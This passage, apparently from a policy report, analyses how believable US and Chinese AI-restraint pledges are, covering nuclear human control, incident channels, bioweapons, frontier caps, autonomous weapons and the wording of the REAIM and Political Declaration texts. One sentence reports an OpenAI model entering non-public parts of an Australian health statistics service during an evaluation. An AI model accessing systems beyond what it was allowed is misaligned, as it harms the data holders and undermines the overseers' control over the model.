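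Pu (2026) argues in *Signaling status through public goods* that China tends to set international agendas while limiting its long-term, costly obligations. The AI organisation and Xi's sentence about human control both fit this pattern. On his account, American behaviour fits it in a different form, since the United States spends heavily on the parts of the international system it considers essential and withdraws from others.

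In Putnam's theory, leaders who are free of domestic pressure can agree to more, but can't easily claim that opposition at home prevents them from conceding more. If a Chinese negotiator says that the army would never accept a limit, American officials are likely to doubt it. They might be wrong, because Chinese ministries, provinces, companies and officers also have to carry out a pledge, and can do it slowly or badly.

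Anyone judging a Chinese declaration should therefore compare the version addressed to the Chinese public with the version for foreigners. If party newspapers and military publications repeat a specific limit, officials will have trouble denying later that it existed. If the limit appears only in English, or only in speeches to developing countries, it was probably not meant to change what Chinese engineers and officers do.

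### Does angering one group convince another?

Most public gestures about AI have no direct effect, as when a president attends a safety summit, denounces one, or signs an order that repeats existing law. Foster (2020) argues in *Strategic Symbolic Politics* that such gestures can still reveal what a politician will do, because pleasing one group in public angers its opponents.

His best-known example comes from the 1992 presidential campaign. At a conference of Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition, Bill Clinton harshly criticised Sister Souljah, a recording artist who had spoken there, over her remarks about killing white people. Jackson was furious. Moderate voters could believe that Clinton would stand up to the left of his party because he had just angered one of its leaders.

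Foster builds on Farrell and Gibbons, but in his model the listeners are unsure which side the politician is on. Each group of listeners decides how much help to give, and the politician then uses that help to make policy. Some help, such as activists' effort, is useful only for the group's own cause, but transferable help can be used against the group that gave it.

Suppose supporters of AI restraint can give a government help worth 3, supporters of racing can give help worth 5, and half of either kind is transferable, meaning it can be used for the opposite purpose. A government that privately wants restraint gets 3 by saying so. If it pretends to favour racing, it gets 5 but can use only 2.5 for restraint, so it tells the truth. A government that wants to race gets 5 by saying so and only 1.5 by pretending to want restraint, so it is honest too. If 80 per cent of the help is transferable,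 the government that wants restraint can get 4 by pretending to favour racing, so a declaration in favour of racing no longer shows what a government wants. In general, both governments are honest only if the transferable share is no larger than the weaker group's help divided by the stronger group's.

AI politics meets this condition only in part. Foster accepts that politicians can use money and votes for any purpose. If the help is entirely transferable, gestures are informative only when the two sides are exactly equal in strength, which practically never happens. A rival can therefore learn little about a government's plans from a statement designed to attract donations from AI investors or to win an election. Other kinds of help are more specific. Safety researchers who would test models for the government wouldn't help it to race, and a company that offers to build a military system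 quickly is no use to a government that wants to slow down. When a government loses this kind of help by making a gesture, a rival should give the gesture more weight.

Trump's speech to the General Assembly is a reasonable test of Foster's argument. He gave it shortly before an election, when most voters thought the technology was moving too fast. A president who wanted only votes would have said something else, so the argument implies that Trump meant what he said. He has shown no sign since of joining a global regime, but he did agree to the incident channel with China that week. By angering people, he showed which camp he belonged to, but not what he would do on every question.

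Foster illustrates his theory with well-chosen examples but doesn't test it against a larger set of cases. Clinton might have won over moderates anyway. The model also leaves out foreign listeners. A rival can watch the angry group, but it has to judge from a distance whether the anger is real and whether the government cares.

One of his results may help interpret race rhetoric. When one side is much weaker, politicians all claim to agree with the stronger side, so nobody learns who means it. If the weaker side grows, the stronger side can tell which politicians really agree with it and puts its resources behind them. Gaining strength can therefore hurt the weaker side at first. Support for AI restraint is now vocal enough that American politicians lose something by attacking it, so a rival that hears fiercer talk about racing in 2026 shouldn't assume that support for restraint has shrunk.

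A popular pledge is more likely to get funding from Congress but, by this argument, is weaker evidence that the person making it means to keep it. With 71 per cent of Americans preferring candidates who want stricter guardrails, an ambitious politician would promise restraint whether or not he meant to deliver it. A declaration by Trump would anger Sacks, many investors and many of his own voters, so Chinese officials could take it more seriously than the same words from a Democrat whose supporters had been asking for them. They would also have to consider whether Trump's supporters in Congress were angry enough to refuse to fund it.

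## Choosing which AI restraints to declare

Once a government knows what its allies and home audiences will tolerate, it has to decide what to promise. Officials and company executives have proposed five main kinds of restraint: keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, warning rivals about AI incidents, keeping AI out of biological weapons, slowing frontier development, and limiting autonomous weapons. A government can be sincere about one and insincere about another, so each pledge needs its own test. Here, a "racing government" is one that would break the pledge under discussion.

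### Human control over nuclear weapons

In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. That summer Britain, France and the United States told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The Biden administration repeated the commitment in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which rejected no first use. The word "informing" extends the promise to steps taken before a leader decides, such as checking whether a missile warning is real.

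In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment. That November Biden met Xi in Lima, and the White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's published summary of the meeting included the same point. Both governments added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

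The two readouts differ mainly in what surrounds this sentence. The American one lists Biden's complaints about Chinese cyberattacks and support for Russia's defence industry. The Chinese one lists Xi's red lines, including Taiwan, and his criticism of American technology restrictions. Each government could show its own public that it had been firm on everything else. Because the sentence appears in both readouts, neither government can easily deny it later. The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 commitment, though. It would still hold if a computer told a president that missiles were coming and how many minutes remained, as long as the president gave the order.

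The commitment has survived since then without becoming more precise. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025 the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, so three governments that had made the pledge didn't want other states to define it. When Bessent described the agreement Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, he spoke of human involvement in "major military actions", as Lawder and Chiacu reported, and didn't mention nuclear weapons. The agreement presumably covers a nuclear launch, which is a major military action by any definition.

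Hardly anyone loses from a pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. Allies who rely on American nuclear weapons don't want a computer to decide when to fire those weapons, and AI companies do little business in missile launch systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI should help with nuclear decisions but must never make them. Political leaders have the strongest reason to keep the pledge, because automating the launch decision would give away their own power.

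Soviet history gives one reason to doubt a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. It still relied on a few officers in a bunker, but Moscow kept it secret, even though guaranteed retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might therefore automate more than it admits. Outsiders can't inspect the software in another state's nuclear command, so the pledge is believable mostly because leaders want to keep control anyway.

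### Warning each other about AI incidents

Bessent's September proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, the two governments published nearly identical sentences about it, with different labels. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be stylistic. It could still cause trouble if American officials took "SI" to mean only the most advanced models while Chinese officials expected to hear about a faulty drone.

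It is also unclear which officials would answer an alert. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations. The officials who meet there deal with tariffs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which are a separate subject. If an AI model attacked a power grid, soldiers would need to hear quickly that it was an accident. A channel inside the trade talks might also stop working during a tariff dispute.

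Little about the channel had become public by late autumn. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what would happen after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions. Neither topic appeared in China's public summary. By early December there was no public sign that the November talks had taken place, though Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in the middle of the month.

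Both sides want to avoid an accidental war, so a promise to have a channel for reporting incidents is easy to believe. A promise to use it is harder to believe, because reporting an incident reveals what a country's models can do and how badly its companies control them. If a rival has a one in four chance of discovering an unreported incident, and the lost trust would then hurt the government by 8 (an invented number), the expected harm from concealment is 2. In that case, the government reports only if admitting the incident would hurt it by less than 2. It is therefore most likely to report incidents that the rival would have noticed anyway.

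The Soviet Union did not promptly tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. They learned of it after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, because the consequences of silence had become clear.

An alert may be false, because a government that had deliberately hacked a rival with an AI model would want to call it an accident afterwards. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, since a real attacker would lose surprise by sending it. The drafter should therefore promise notification within a stated number of hours and try to define what has to be reported. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a definition in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might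 involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria of this kind one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Allies would mind being left out of the channel. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and Australia would have wanted to know before China did. Companies would have to report their failures to their own government quickly enough for it to warn another government, and would worry that the details might reach competitors. American hawks may dislike telling China about weaknesses in American systems. These drawbacks are modest, and a drafter can reduce them by limiting what an alert contains and sending allies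 a copy.

Mistrust could still leave the line unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had telephone links for such calls. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that specialists saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

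### Keeping AI out of biological weapons

Roytburg reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, rather than a government, proposed this pledge at the Security Council in September. States have mostly accepted it already. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means or to help anyone else do so, and China, Russia and the United States are all members. Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

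A new declaration would add something only if it covered help from companies' models as well as the state's own laboratories. A promise such as "We will not use AI to make biological weapons" would repeat the Biological Weapons Convention, whose history shows how little such a promise proves. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention still has no routine inspections, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001.

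The other version would commit a government to stopping AI models released in its territory from helping anyone make a biological weapon. A rival can partly check compliance by buying access to an American model, or downloading a Chinese one, and asking it dangerous questions. If the model answers, the rival has evidence that the government isn't enforcing its pledge. Each side also wants the other to succeed, because a terrorist who learned from an American model how to make a pathogen could start an epidemic in China. The rival can't test models that a company or an army keeps to itself, so it has to trust the government about the state's own laboratories.

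Voters and generals would hardly object, and the big American companies already try to block such requests. Developers of open models would have the most to lose. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a strict reading of the pledge might rule out releasing any capable open model. China promotes open models to developing countries, so Beijing could accept the principle and still suspect that the detailed rules were meant to favour closed models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A drafter can ease that suspicion by defining the pledge by what a model will help with and letting developers choose how to comply. For example, they could remove dangerous biological data before training, which can work for open models too, though its effectiveness against a determined user is uncertain.

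The pledge would be fairly easy to believe for released models. But a rival would learn almost nothing from it about secret weapons work, so a drafter shouldn't offer it as evidence about that work.

### Slowing or capping frontier development

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that nations should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months".

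*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four parts of the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham's proposal is mainly about openness and inspection. It does not limit the size of a model, the computing power used to train it or the speed of development, although his warning was about speed.

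That makes the compact easier for other governments to accept. Xi has already endorsed human control in general terms, and Trump could sign a statement of principle without telling any company to slow down. The clauses on disclosure and independent checks would have more effect, and outsiders could see whether companies were obeying them. Britain loses little by proposing the compact, because it isn't one of the two countries racing for the lead, so its proposal isn't evidence of what Washington or Beijing would give up.

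Britain's government also wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although MPs are pressing for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Passing the law first would have bound the government and shown other governments that it was serious. Most governments would probably wait too, because waiting protects their companies from rules that nobody else follows.

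The American government has refused to slow down. Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Such public statements make any later American promise to slow down less credible. If losing the lead would be worse than anything else, no second audience could deter the government from breaking that promise.

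China has been no keener. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that Beijing dismissed the American industry's own slowdown proposal as fearmongering. A few days after the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted a fair system of AI governance centred on the United Nations and was willing to keep talking to the United States. His remarks, reported in Japanese in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), stress spreading AI's benefits and don't mention a limit on development.

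Both refusals make sense because the two governments have different slowdowns in mind. Suppose American companies are ahead by eight months of full-speed progress. If only the Americans halve their pace for a year, they make six months of progress while the Chinese make twelve, and the lead shrinks to two months. Trump rejects this kind of slowdown. If both sides halve their pace, the lead stays at eight months of progress, but Chinese companies need sixteen months to reach the point where the Americans are today. A mutual slowdown therefore delays a country that expects to catch up.

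American chip policy strengthens that suspicion. In the week of their November summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres, Lawder and Chiacu reported. A Chinese official who heard an American proposal for a joint cap that week could take it as another way to keep China behind. China also seems to expect a long race. Stan reported in September that its customs service was blocking Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed for sale, and Bessent said in November that few Chinese companies were ordering them as China tried to build its own.

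The other difficulty with a cap is the burden on companies. The four other pledges let most AI businesses carry on as before. A cap would stop the most valuable companies in the United States from making the product their investors paid for, and some of them would fight it in Congress and in court. The leading companies disagree about whether they want a law at all, as the previous section described. Even a sincere president might be unable to impose a cap, and a rival would have to allow for that.

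Checking compliance would also be hard. Satellites can find a large data centre, and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but from outside they can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms can also produce a stronger model with the same computing power, so a cap on computing power wouldn't limit capability for long. Inspectors inside data centres might solve some of this, but companies would have to let foreigners into the places where they keep their most valuable secrets.

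A government that wants to promise some restraint could start with disclosure and outside testing, as Burnham proposes, or pledge to slow down if its rival does the same and accepts inspection. The condition would reassure domestic audiences who fear falling behind, but a racing government could make the same offer if it was sure its rival would refuse.

### Developing autonomous weapons and using them

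A government can promise not to use a weapon or not to build it. Most existing commitments on autonomous weapons concern use. China told UN talks in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but deliberately left out their development. The American directive requires human judgment over the use of force but allows the armed forces to develop autonomous systems. Trump and Xi's agreement in November was about launching military operations.

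A promise not to use a weapon reassures a rival much less than a promise not to build it. An army that has built and tested drones that can choose their own targets can break a promise not to use them within minutes of a war beginning, while an army that has never built them would need months or years, which gives the rival warning. Chemical weapons are the obvious precedent. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use, but the great powers went on making and storing them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China. Germany, Britain and the United States didn't use gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, probably more from fear of retaliation than because of the promise. When governments banned development and production in 1993, they also agreed to declare their stocks, destroy them and let inspectors in.

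Inspectors could count shells and visit factories, but a software update may be enough to let a drone attack without waiting for an operator. An inspector who found no autonomous mode would learn little about whether the drone would have one the next day. Civilian companies also do some of the development, since the software that lets a delivery drone avoid a tree has military uses. A promise not to develop autonomous weapons is therefore worth more to a rival and is harder for it to check.

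A pledge to limit development also brings greater losses at home and among allies than a pledge to limit use. Limits on use don't affect research budgets or contracts, and officers can expect to revisit them in a war. A pledge on development would cancel programmes, anger military contractors and leave a country without a defence if its rival cheated. Allies on NATO's eastern border would worry most because they expect to fight under jamming.

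These losses could make a development pledge more believable, since a government that meant to keep racing would not want to anger its generals and allies for nothing, but only if the anger is real. The people who would be angriest are also the easiest to reassure in secret. A racing government could tell its generals and contractors that the programme will continue under another name, and they would then only pretend to complain. Open budget documents and a free press make such secret assurances harder, so these losses are better evidence of sincerity for the United States than for China.

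A government might avoid some of these problems with a narrower development pledge, such as a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines, which are large, expensive and few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Russia has already developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead, so such a pledge would distinguish between governments as a general promise of human control doesn't. It would do little about the small drones that worry soldiers most.

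### Are the acceptable pledges empty?

A pledge is easiest to believe when no audience loses much from it and a racing government would lose something by making it falsely. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons come closest to meeting both conditions. Pledges about incident channels and AI help with biological weapons also do fairly well, because even a government that is racing in every other way wants to avoid an accidental war or an epidemic. Pledges to limit frontier development are harder to believe, because a government could win the race by making one falsely.

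One objection to this pattern is that a rival learns almost nothing from a pledge everybody can accept, because a racing government will make it too. Suppose the rival starts out 50 per cent sure that the speaker is restrained on frontier AI. Suppose also that every restrained government promises human control over nuclear weapons, and that nine out of ten governments racing on frontier AI do the same. After hearing the promise, the rival should be about 53 per cent sure.

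Political scientists have long had a similar worry about treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements ask for little that they wouldn't have done anyway. On this view, the near-perfect compliance one can expect with the nuclear pledge isn't a diplomatic achievement, because leaders never wanted to hand the decision to AI.

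The objection is right that these pledges reveal little about general restraint. Beijing would probably acknowledge the nuclear commitment politely without accepting it as proof of American moderation on AI in general. To show broader moderation, the government has to give up something it values, such as a weapon its own air force wants.

But a pledge can be useful without revealing anything about the speaker's character, because governments sometimes need to know which of several acceptable things the other side will do. If American officials took "AI incident" to mean any serious loss of control over a model, while Chinese officials took it to mean an attack on a military system, an American warning about a runaway program could set off an alarm in Beijing. Either definition would work if both sides used it, and a shared text lets them agree on one. Even a government racing to develop AI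 would keep to that text for its own sake, just as a reckless driver still keeps to the correct side of the road.

Nuclear control has a somewhat similar structure. A government that believes its rival is automating launch decisions must worry about faster and less predictable attacks, and may automate in response. If it believes the rival keeps people in charge, it would rather do the same. Either outcome could last once it began. A joint statement helps each government expect the better outcome, and officials on both sides can cite it against colleagues who want to automate.

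The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a good example of how much a limited pledge can do. The American military accepted it after President Kennedy promised to continue testing underground, and both superpowers did so for more than 25 years. The treaty was little indication of whether either was slowing the arms race, but it ended the radioactive fallout from their own tests, which much of the public had wanted.

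Coordination of this kind works only if each side would keep the pledge as long as the other did. If Bessent's description is correct, frontier development doesn't meet that condition, because a country would gain more by racing while its rival stood still than by slowing down too. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for whoever built it would disagree, and would see a slowdown as much more like the nuclear case. Much of the disagreement over whether a frontier pledge could ever be believed is about which view is right, or at least which one the two governments believe.

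Narrow pledges can also build a record, provided that the other side can see them being kept. Every answered call on an incident line is a small piece of evidence. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes the case in its title for starting early, and the habit it means is one "of talking". Years of not automating nuclear launches produce no such evidence, which gives a drafter a reason to put effort into the incident channel even though the nuclear pledge is easier to believe. The channel's record would still be evidence mainly about incidents, because a government could answer calls promptly for ten years while training larger and larger models.

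| Pledge | What it would change | Who would lose most | What governments had declared by early December 2026 | Can a rival believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Little, unless it also covers missile-warning software | Almost nobody | US, UK and France in 2022; US and China in 2024 | Yes for the launch decision, less so for warning systems |
| Notifying each other of AI incidents | Companies and officials would have to report failures fast | Companies, and allies left out of the channel | US and China agreed to a channel, with no public threshold or staffing | Yes that the line will exist, only partly that both sides will use it |
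| No AI help with biological weapons | Developers would have to make released models refuse dangerous requests | Developers of open models | No new joint pledge, but the 1972 convention already bans the weapons | Largely for released models, little for secret laboratories |
| Slowing or capping frontier development | Leading companies would train fewer or smaller models | Leading companies, and whichever country expects to win | The US refuses, China calls the industry's proposal fearmongering, and Britain proposes safeguards without a cap | Hardly, without inspection and a law |
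| Not developing autonomous weapons | Armed forces would cancel programmes | Armed forces, contractors and exposed allies | Mostly limits on use | Hardly for small drones, more for large uncrewed nuclear systems |

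## Choosing the wording, the forum and the supporting acts

In February 2023 the US State Department published a declaration on how armed forces should use AI, and no other government publicly endorsed it. The department published a revised version that November, and more than 30 governments endorsed it straight away. American policy on military AI was much the same in both months, so comparing the two versions is a good way to see which wording kept other governments from endorsing the first.

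### How the Political Declaration got its signatures

The first version had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted. The second, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten. These changes matter most to a drafter:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
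|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States should "maintain human control and involvement" in actions critical to using them | No clause |
| People's role | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Law | "effective steps" so that AI "will only be used" lawfully | "appropriate steps" so that AI "will be used" lawfully |
| Failures | Systems must have the ability to "disengage or deactivate" | "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
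| Records | "auditable" | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Exports | States should discuss applying the practices to what they export | No mention |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, regards most of the changes as minor or as improvements. Some were improvements, such as the new warning about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without thinking about it. But several others loosened a promise. Changing "effective" steps to "appropriate" ones, for example, means the steps no longer have to work, only to suit the circumstances in the judgment of the government taking them.

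The firmer wording on records doesn't help a rival either. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that nobody outside a state's defence establishment is meant to do the auditing. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had worked on the declaration.

The biggest loss was the nuclear clause. According to Depp, many of the new signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. American officials had taken the clause almost word for word from their 2022 nuclear review, whose intended foreign readers were China and Russia. In a text open to every state, it put off governments that have no nuclear weapons and want nobody else to have them. Removing it didn't change American policy, but it was the only clause that named a specific decision and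 kept people in charge of it.

Within two weeks, 45 countries had endorsed the text, as Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*, and by March 2024 the number was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China was not among them. Depp points out that India, Israel and Pakistan had neither signed nor said anything about human control of their nuclear weapons. Depp adds that a text signed only by states that already agree with it does little to change behaviour.

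The February version had also angered campaigners for a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes an official of the Stop Killer Robots coalition who called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Their anger gives a rival no evidence of restraint, because they were complaining that the United States had promised too little.

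### What the qualifiers give and what they cost

A drafter can judge how much a qualifier weakens a promise by asking what a government would have to do to break that promise. If nobody can name such an act, a racing government can sign as easily as a restrained one, and its rival learns nothing from the signature.

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs ten times in the two pages of the November declaration. Armed forces like the word because it leaves the decision to them, and it helps allies with different laws and doctrines to sign the same text. Steene and Jenks give a better reason, arguing that safeguards and tests should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, including payroll, recruitment, intelligence and weapons, and no exact rule could suit both a payroll program and a missile defence system.

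This is a good defence of the word in a text with such a wide scope, but it doesn't work for a text about weapons alone. The Pentagon has used the same formula about "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons since 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) described the latest revision as a missed opportunity to clarify it. A drafter who wants a stricter word therefore has to narrow the subject first. For example, "A person will check every missile warning before it reaches the president" is specific enough that an official could be caught breaking the promise.

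Smaller qualifiers can be honest. The signatories promise to "minimize unintended bias", and a promise to eliminate all bias would have been false from the start. Steene and Jenks explain that nobody could eliminate bias completely, and that some bias is deliberate, as when an army wants software to favour air defence officers for promotion.

"Fully" did far more work in April 2018, when China proposed at UN talks in Geneva to ban the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its position paper, as Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes it, gave such weapons five characteristics:

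1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and can expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

By this standard, as Kania observes, a drone with an off switch isn't a lethal autonomous weapon, and neither is one that can tell a soldier from a civilian. Campaigners and many developing countries heard a great power support a ban, while the Chinese armed forces could go on developing everything they were likely to want. China's companies were also safe, since the paper warned against conclusions that might "impede the development of AI technology". Rivals learned very little from the declaration, because hardly any general wants a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills at random, and even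 a government in an arms race would gladly give it up.

China may still have been sincere about limiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. Kania thinks the army was unlikely to deploy them, since its commanders prize central control and distrust even human subordinates who act on their own. She also suggests that Beijing may have wanted to put pressure on democracies whose publics dislike such weapons, which could be true even if China was sincere.

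In a later working paper, China (2022) called the definition "the key of negotiating any practical control measures" and warned that broader discussions would produce more disagreement. This is reasonable, because states can hardly ban a weapon they haven't defined. But whichever state writes the definition also decides which of its own programmes the ban would cover.

The word "major" limits a promise to large events. Bessent used it in November 2026 to describe the military actions in which Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans. It leaves both armed forces free to automate small engagements, and each government can decide afterwards whether a strike was major. The rival learns that people will make the biggest decisions, which it probably assumed already. A list of the actions covered would restrict the armed forces more and give the rival more information. It might include any strike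 on the territory of a nuclear-armed state and any attack on that state's satellites or warning radars.

### Who signed the three summit texts

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a legally non-binding text that governments can choose to endorse.

| Summit | Nuclear clause | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
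|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | No | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | No | 45 | No | No |

REAIM (2023), held in The Hague, produced a *Call to Action* that asks almost nothing of governments except further study and discussion. It warns in one sentence that slow adoption of AI "may result in a military disadvantage" and that premature adoption "may result in inadvertent harm", so a defence minister can quote the first half at home and a disarmament ambassador the second half abroad. The signatories also promised to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions, which is compatible with any degree of automation because a government can always name a responsible officer after the event. Every permanent member of the Security Council endorsed the text except Russia, which the organisers hadn't invited. Brazil, India, Israel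 and South Africa were among the states that did not endorse it, according to the note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

The nuclear clause that had been dropped from the Political Declaration returned in Seoul, where REAIM (2024) adopted a *Blueprint for Action* that used nearly the same words and added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". A state that rejects nuclear weapons could now support human control over them without appearing to accept them. The added phrase didn't weaken the commitment, so it is a better model for drafters than the word "appropriate".

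Other clauses in the *Blueprint* have equally obvious audiences. It says that controls on dangerous military AI should not undermine "equitable access" to civilian benefits, a concern of developing countries. It also says that efforts on responsible AI should "not hamper" research and development, an assurance that generals and companies wanted. The South Korean Foreign Ministry counted 61 supporting states, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China wasn't one of them.

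Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. So China probably didn't object to the principle. An analyst can't tell from the list of signatures whether it disliked the wider phrase about "informing" decisions, some other clause, or the idea of accepting nuclear commitments in a forum run by an American ally.

The 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña produced *Pathways to Action*, a more practical text. It recommends audit trails, legal reviews of new weapons, training before operational use and a national official in charge of responsible AI. The measures that would reveal the most to a rival come with the loosest conditions. Governments should share their policies "where consistent with national security" and arrange visits to one another's facilities "where feasible", so a government racing its rivals could share nothing and still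 comply fully.

Even so, fewer states signed. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that 35 of the 85 governments present signed on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

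*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes the missing nuclear clause as unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to set conditions on how they use their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States had endorsed the clause in Seoul. Non-nuclear states had objected to such a clause in 2023 for the opposite reason, so any drafter who includes one has to satisfy both groups.

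Three summits are too few to prove that weaker texts attract more signatures, especially since American policy changed between the second and third. But the only text that both the United States and China endorsed was also the one with the weakest commitments.

### The word "elaborate"

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years elaborating an "international instrument" on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a word. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that some countries objected to "negotiate" and the parties settled on "elaborate".

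The noun chosen for an agreement matters as much as the verb. A month earlier, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that states finish a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's existing protocols are binding treaties, so "protocol" would have pointed towards another one, whereas an "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration.

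The mandate lets most states, which wanted binding rules, tell their publics that work has begun, while the United States and Russia, which were reluctant to be bound, can tell their armed forces that they have agreed to nothing. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", but it goes further than earlier mandates, under which experts were already elaborating "possible measures". States now accept that the talks should end in a text, although they haven't said whether the text would bind anyone.

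### Choosing who has to agree

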